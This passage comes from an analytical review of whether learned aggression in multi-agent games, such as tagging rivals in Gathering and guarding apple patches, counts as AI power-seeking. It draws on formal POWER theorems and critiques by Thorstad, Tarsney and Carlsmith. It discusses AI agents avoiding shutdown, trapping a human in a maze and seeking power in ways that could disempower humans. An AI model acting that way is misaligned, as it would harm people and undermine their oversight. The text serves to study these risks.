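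Sharing a world also weakens the link between POWER and having options. An extra option never hurts an agent that is alone, but a player in a game can gain by giving one up. Turner mentions the driver in Chicken who tears off the steering wheel, which forces the other driver to swerve. With the payoffs given earlier, a player whose opponent will go straight can get at most 1, by swerving. If that player visibly destroys its ability to swerve, the opponent's best response is to swerve, and the player gets 4. Losing an option has raised the player's POWER from 1 to 4. Turner sets such commitments aside as a separate problem, but a theory of conflict would need to include them, because a reputation for never backing down may help an agent more than being able to back down.

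### A human and a faster learner on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) measured a version of POWER for two agents that move around the same grid over many steps. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They assumed that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human seems not to learn at all.

They drew a random goal for the human and computed the human's best policy against an AI that moved at random. They then froze the human's policy, drew a random goal for the AI, and computed the AI's best policy against the frozen human. After repeating this for many pairs of goals, they calculated each agent's average future reward from every combination of positions.

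Thus only the AI's POWER is an average best response, as in Stavrianos's definition. The human keeps a policy designed for a world in which the AI moves aimlessly, so the human's score measures how well that outdated policy performs, not how well the human could do by adapting.

Harris and Suo measured agreement by correlating the two agents' POWER across all combinations of positions. A correlation of 1 means that situations that are good for one agent are also good for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for the other. When the agents always had identical goals, the correlation was 1.

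The main experiments used a 31-cell maze and statistically unrelated goals. In one version, the agents could share a cell, giving 961 combinations of positions. In the other they could not, which left 930 combinations and meant they could block each other.

| Discount factor | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

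All four correlations are negative. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and conclude that agents with unrelated goals will tend to compete. On a smaller 3 × 3 grid, they also varied how often the two goals were identical. The correlation in POWER reached zero when the goals were identical about a fifth of the time and unrelated otherwise.

Preventing agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. With a discount factor of 0.1, adjacent agents got in each other's way, so both had less POWER. Since both did better apart, their interests conflicted less. In one position, when the agents could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in the next corridor cell and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. When they couldn't, these values fell to 0.640 and 0.651, so the human was now worse off with the AI in the next cell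 than at the junction.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER there. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9. In the invented Gathering example, attacking was also worthwhile only for a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

However, much of the competition comes from the way Harris and Suo defined the goals. They drew a separate random reward for every combination of the two positions, so when the AI takes a step, the human faces a completely different set of rewards even if it stands still. The goals are unrelated to each other, but each agent's reward depends directly on the other's position.

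If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own position, and the agents could share cells, each agent's POWER would also depend only on its own position. The correlation across all 961 combinations would be exactly zero. The values of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore depend entirely on the assumption that each agent's reward is tied to the other's position.

The trapping result is closer to the exclusion seen in the commons game, because one agent physically confines another. But the same assumption probably contributes to the trapping too. An AI that cared only about its own position would gain little by guarding a corridor, whereas an agent that guards apples keeps food that others would have eaten. A fairer test of whether unrelated interests turn into competition would reward both agents for food from a shared supply and vary the size of that supply.

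The correlations also describe situations rather than behaviour. They weight every combination of positions equally, including those the agents would rarely reach, and do not measure how often the AI actually trapped the human. Harris and Suo present their results as examples chosen from hundreds of experiments to show that these effects can occur, rather than as a systematic study. They also note that the AI's initial random policy affects the results and that real rewards are usually sparser than the ones they used.

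### From most goals to actual agents

Theorems about most possible goals, even if correct, do not establish which goals agents will actually have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of what the argument for catastrophic AI risk requires. Power could be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The risk argument requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

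The examples above give some support to this distinction. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each additional option adds less value than the one before, so an agent that prefers more options would not necessarily give up anything to get them. Agents in the Gathering game, however, have no concern for their rivals to weigh against collecting apples, because only apples count in their reward.

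Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown and then move, with little argument, to a claim about taking resources from others. The gap is real, though Turner and colleagues label the second claim a conjecture. An agent may be able to avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, and disempowering others can remove options as well as add them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that an agent that disempowers others may have fewer of them to interact with. For example, a wolf in Wolfpack that drove away its partner would lose the larger reward for a joint capture.

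Another objection concerns how goals are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Suppose that Dreamland has ten states in the earlier example, and that the agent can still settle in one of three other states instead. The highest number now lands in Dreamland in 10 of 13 shuffles on average, so for most goals the agent does best by going there.

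This prediction seems more likely to be wrong than right, because a capable agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. If so, counting states does not reliably predict what such an agent would do, and the theorem's predictions depend on how the researcher divides the world into states. If the prediction is right, shutdown avoidance is easy to fix.

Thorstad's last challenge is that training does not assign an agent's values to outcomes at random. It is not luck that a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training could do the same for an AI. A result about most possible goals therefore doesn't imply the same about most trained agents. But the challenge doesn't show that training will produce harmless goals, which would require evidence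 about training.

Turner has since raised a related doubt in a note at the top of his website's copy of Stavrianos's post. He calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Reward changes the agent during training, and the trained agent may not be pursuing reward. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, and a trained network's policy may only resemble one of these.

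Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the idea that they will. The paper is partly a response to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney treats an option as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

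In practice, most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In a version of one of his examples with four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Suppose an agent values an acceptable outcome at 1 and any other at 0.

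| | Agent that accepts any of three outcomes | Agent that accepts only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Whether protection from a bad result or the ability to promote a good one gives an agent more power depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that accepts every result but one benefits more from protection against that result, while an agent that accepts only one result benefits more from being able to promote it.

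The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer this to having little influence, unless it would have to give up a great deal to get it or can already expect a good outcome without it. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict more about an AI that has a real chance of such power than about agents in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other options. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first kind of agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

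In Tarsney's sense, too, one agent can have power without taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Each friend's power depends on how the others would respond, just as POWER in Stavrianos's game depends on the other players' strategies. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others could not prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly a contest, but he leaves open exactly when agents that seek power for themselves also have reason to take it from others.

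## Is the aggression learned in these games a form of power-seeking?

Agents in the apple games learn to tag each other because it brings them more apples, so tagging is instrumental, but calling it power-seeking is a larger claim. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. By that standard, tagging a rival is power-seeking only if it would also help agents that want something other than apples. The Gathering and commons experiments never varied the agents' goal, so they can't directly show whether it would.

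Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking is narrower still, covering only efforts to gain power that the designers did not intend and that come from a problem with the system's objectives. Tagging in Gathering doesn't fit, because the researchers wanted agents to collect apples, rewarded exactly that, and included the beam to find out whether conflict would emerge. That leaves open whether tagging counts as power-seeking in the wider sense, which doesn't require a faulty objective.

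### The argument for yes

The case for reading the games this way has four steps:

1. Hitting a rival earns no reward.
2. Agents learn to do it anyway, because it leaves more apples for them.
3. Agents that look further ahead do it more, and so do agents with larger networks.
4. So disabling rivals is instrumentally useful to capable learners.

To reach power-seeking, the argument also has to assume that disabling rivals would be useful for most other goals.

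Gathering and the commons game are designed so that hitting another agent with the beam earns no reward. Some other games with a beam do reward hits, such as Laser Tag, where a tag earns a point.

The link between aggression and competition for apples is also well supported. Gathering agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. Agents in the commons game stopped tagging while apples were plentiful and resumed when apples ran short. Leibo and colleagues write that competition over apples is the only possible motive for tagging, but that competition can involve fear as well as greed, so a high beam rate could partly reflect self-defense.

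In the commons experiment with a single armed agent, that agent tagged the other eleven even though they could not tag it back. An agent therefore doesn't need to be under threat to learn this behavior.

The claim about capable learners is weaker. An agent with a high discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, which is closer to a preference than an ability. A larger replay memory, which gives an agent more experience to learn from, made attacks rarer. Larger networks made Gathering agents more aggressive but Wolfpack agents more cooperative.

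Press coverage of the network result was divided. HuffPost's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* opened with warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about the existential threat from AI, and presented the experiment as an insight into the psychology of selfish machines. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) repeated the researchers' plain explanation that aiming is complicated.

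Leibo and colleagues add that competing and cooperating can both require skills that are hard to learn. Agents need coordination to block a rival's way, and also to stand aside and let a partner through a narrow corridor. How a more capable learner behaves therefore depends on which of these earns more reward and which is harder to learn.

The games still support the narrower conclusion that disabling rivals can be useful to agents competing for a scarce good, and that learners with enough foresight and skill can discover this.

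### What a tag takes and what it gives

POWER averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals, so it offers a way to check the missing assumption. The effect on the victim is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent can earn reward only while in play, and its prospects when it returns are the same as before. A 25-step time-out delays all its future reward by 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that future is now worth $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%, of what it was worth before. The agent has lost

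$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$$

The victim's loss is 22% whether it is rewarded for eating apples, standing in a corner or following another agent, because the calculation does not depend on its goal. Its POWER, averaged over any set of such goals, therefore also falls by 22%.

The loss does depend on the length of the time-out and on how far-sighted the victim is:

| Time-out | Loss with discount factor 0.9 | Loss with 0.99 | Loss with 0.999 |
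|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 25 steps | 93% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 200 steps | almost 100% | 87% | 18% |
| permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Far-sighted agents are more willing to attack, but they also lose less from a single tag. An agent that cared only about its long-run average reward would lose nothing from one time-out of any fixed length, but would lose a great deal from repeated tagging. In the hypothetical Gathering cycle, where the attacker spends 10 steps attacking and 25 steps alone, the victim is absent 71% of the time.

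The calculation leaves out goals that an agent can achieve while it is out of play. An agent whose goal was to keep apples on the trees, for example, would lose nothing by being removed, and might gain if its absence left more apples uneaten. In the commons game, even an agent whose goal is to eat apples might return to a richer patch.

The attacker's gain depends much more on its goal. In the invented world with 0.4 apples per step and a discount factor of 0.99, three agents with different goals might each normally earn 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 20. The first is rewarded for eating apples, the second for standing on a particular square, and the third for staying beside the other agent. An attack takes 10 steps, during which the attacker earns nothing, and removes the other agent for 25 steps.

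The table shows how much each agent gains or loses by attacking. In the right-hand column, the other agent will certainly tag it unless it attacks first.

| The attacker's goal | Other agent is peaceful | Other agent is about to tag it |
|---|---|---|
| Eat apples | +2.1 | +6.5 |
| Stand on a particular square | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Stay beside the other agent | −5.9 | −1.5 |

When the other agent is peaceful, attacking helps only the apple eater. The agent on its square wastes 10 steps, and the one that needs company also loses its companion. If goals came only from the first two rows, attacking would help on average only if at least 48% of those goals were about apples. The missing assumption therefore fails in this example unless a large share of agents compete for the same thing.

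Attacking would also benefit the agent that gets no reward from apples whenever its chance of being tagged by the other agent was above about 43%. This is the most plausible way for a general instrumental goal to arise in these games, because an agent must stay in play to achieve almost any goal on the grid. But it requires a rival that is already likely to shoot, and even then it doesn't apply to every goal.

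So tagging a rival lowers the rival's POWER for almost any goal but helps the attacker with only some. Tagging also fails the strictest test Tarsney proposes, under which the more powerful option offers everything the other does and more. Removing a rival lets the attacker collect the rival's apples but rules out anything that requires the rival.

### Where the games depart from the theory

Every agent in Gathering wants the same apples. Ordinary economics predicts that agents will compete for a scarce good they all want, so no theory of power is needed to predict this competition. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, is about resources that help agents with different goals.

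Eating an apple gives an agent a point and nothing else. It doesn't keep the agent alive, make it faster or lengthen its beam, and the agent can't exchange an apple for anything, so apples aren't a general-purpose resource. The closest thing to one in the game is time in play, which an agent loses when it is tagged.

The maze experiment by Harris and Suo has a range of goals but no scarce resource, and the reverse is true of Gathering.

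Another gap is that the single-agent theorems are about optimal agents, not trained ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent has learned one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces a new choice about whether to shut down.

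It is hard to say whether a Gathering agent has learned a goal in this sense. An agent with the goal of getting apples and an agent with a habit of shooting could behave the same way where food is scarce. Each agent sees its opponent in red, so the habit could be as simple as firing when something red lines up with the beam. Moving the agents to a world with plentiful apples would help distinguish the two, because an agent that fired only to get more apples would have no reason to keep firing. Leibo and colleagues did run trained policies in other conditions, but to measure payoffs.

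*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the same difficulty with experiments where a system appears to learn the wrong goal. Researchers can observe the behavior but can't tell from it what goal the system has learned, or whether it has one. The reasoning in Turner's later note on Stavrianos's post implies that a reward for apples does not by itself show that an agent wants apples, let alone power.

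Stavrianos's theorem also requires a constant-sum game, which Gathering is not, although scarcity brings it closer to one. When apples are so scarce that one agent could eat all of them, each apple it gets is one its rival doesn't, and the total changes only because fighting takes time. When apples are abundant, one agent's harvest doesn't reduce the other's.

*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up to *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, places games on a scale from constant-sum to identical payoffs. POWER is scarce in constant-sum games but, according to a partial result, not in games with identical payoffs. Agents attack more as food runs short, which is consistent with this result. It supports the result only loosely, because how often agents fire their beams does not measure POWER, and a simple calculation of apples gained and lost predicts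 the same rise in attacks.

The gains from an attack in Gathering also don't last. The victim comes back with all its abilities, and the map resets after 1,000 steps. An agent can't use what it wins in one fight to make the next one easier, whereas worries about power-seeking AI usually concern advantages that are hard to reverse.

Territory comes closer to power-seeking, because removal lasts for the rest of the episode. Yet two of the three groups trained in Territory: Rooms seem to have kept mostly to themselves. This evidence is limited, but it doesn't suggest that longer-lasting gains automatically lead to more fighting.

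The agents also have few actions available. One of the eight actions in Gathering fires a beam whose only use is to remove rivals. An agent still acting at random fires it on about one step in eight, so it is almost certain to learn what the beam does. It can't trade, make promises or build anything. An agent in a world with more options might never try an attack, or might find a better way to get reward.

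In the commons game, an attacker also loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming, as Perolat and colleagues point out. It isn't penalized and doesn't lose the trust of agents that saw the attack, although a rival can shoot back when it returns.

### Is a guarded territory power or income?

The single armed agent in the commons game might seem a better example of power-seeking, because it took control of part of the map. In Perolat and colleagues' economic terms, it turned a shared resource into a private good.

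The armed agent stayed in a smaller area than the others. This alone doesn't count against power-seeking, because POWER measures what an agent could do, and the armed agent was free to leave. It may also have stayed because a larger area would have been too hard to defend.

A more useful sign would be whether the agent held more than it could use. In the invented plus-shaped patch, an agent that always leaves three apples gets about 0.1 new apples per step. If it can eat at most 0.5 per step, five such patches are enough. An agent whose only goal is to eat apples has no use for a sixth, except perhaps as a backup. An agent building up its ability to pursue other goals might take the sixth patch anyway, if guarding it took little effort.

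Perolat and colleagues measured how much of the map each agent used and how much it collected. These measurements don't show whether the armed agent held more apples than it could eat. The agent could have been protecting its income, which would explain everything they observed and is the simpler explanation because its training rewarded only income.

The eleven agents that were shut out lost access to the healthiest apples, whether or not the aggression was power-seeking. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes acquiring resources, and an agent can do that without seeking any power beyond the resource itself.

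### What simple learners found on their own

Someone who sees power-seeking in these games could accept all these differences and still make a strong reply. The agents had tiny networks, did not reason about how their rivals learn, and were rewarded only for apples. No one told them to disable their rivals, yet they learned that doing so was useful. This is much of what the informal argument from Omohundro and Bostrom predicts: an agent with a harmless goal can act against others because they are in its way.

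The reply is also relevant to why clear examples of power-seeking were hard to find. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* described the conceptual and formal arguments as relatively strong but the empirical evidence as weak. It found some demonstrations in toy environments, citing *The Off-Switch Game* but not Gathering, and no convincing real-world example. One explanation it considered was that AI systems were not yet capable or goal-directed enough.

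Gathering agents were much less capable than the language models of 2023, but they still learned to disable rivals. Agents need very little ability to learn this when the world is small, the action is always available and it increases reward. Someone who attributes the lack of examples of power-seeking to a lack of capability therefore has to explain why tagging doesn't count, perhaps by pointing to its narrow purpose.

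The same review distinguishes stating a wish for power from acting to get it. Language models of the time gave answers that indicated a willingness to acquire resources, but they might have been imitating text from their training data. Tagging is better evidence than those answers in one respect, because it is an action that affects another agent.

The tagging in Gathering is only weak evidence, though, that agents with most goals tend to disempower others, because people who doubt this prediction would have expected tagging too. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 50% chance of being true, and thinks tagging was 95% likely if it is true and 90% likely if it is false. The second figure is high because all the agents want the same apples. Observing the tagging should then raise that person's confidence in the prediction to only about 51%. An experiment in which agents had unrelated goals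 would be far more informative, because people who accept the prediction and people who doubt it would expect different results.

### How writing on AI risk uses the games

Some writers have explicitly used a different game, hide-and-seek, to argue about power-seeking. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents played it in a world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. In another version, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith suggests that a similar dynamic could arise between humans and AI systems.

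Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make the claim more directly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describing the hiders' use of tools as an instrumental goal that made the agents more powerful. They reason that more intelligent agents might also come to seek power and resources, since these are often instrumental goals too.

Hide-and-seek is in some ways better evidence of power-seeking than Gathering. A ramp has several uses, and the hiders had to discover that keeping it from the seekers was worthwhile. Locking up every movable object also looks more like general control than removing one rival for 25 steps, as agents do in Gathering. But the game gives hiders and seekers fixed, opposed goals, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would want the ramps under many different goals.

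Carlsmith also suggests that real systems might behave differently, because training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe and may produce habits of thought that avoid such plans altogether. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and schemes to send electricity only to one town, but never considers power-seeking plans. Nothing in the basic Gathering game discouraged tagging, so its agents had no chance to develop such habits.

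In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite Leibo and colleagues' experiment for a different purpose, in a discussion of conflict. They also cite results from GovSim, in which 15 language models managed a fishery, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents could repeat or speed up the tragedy of the commons. Joel Leibo is a co-author of the paper.

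Under one definition, conflict is any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. If two Gathering agents shoot at each other and collect 143 apples each, the outcome is conflict, because each would collect 200 if neither shot. Neither has gained power over the other, however. Conversely, an agent that guards a patch its rivals would have stripped gains control of it, but the outcome may waste nothing and so not count as conflict. Evidence of conflict is therefore not automatically evidence of power-seeking.

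Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including the problem of giving an AI the right goals, so their choice of category is not a judgment against the power-seeking interpretation. They are concerned that solving that problem would not be enough, because agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict when those people's interests diverge. The apple games illustrate this well, because their agents can end up fighting without a faulty goal or a desire for power.

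One of their hypothetical examples is closer to power-seeking than tagging is. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. The reservations are useful whatever the user wants for dinner, and they leave everyone else with fewer choices, without the assistant attacking anyone.
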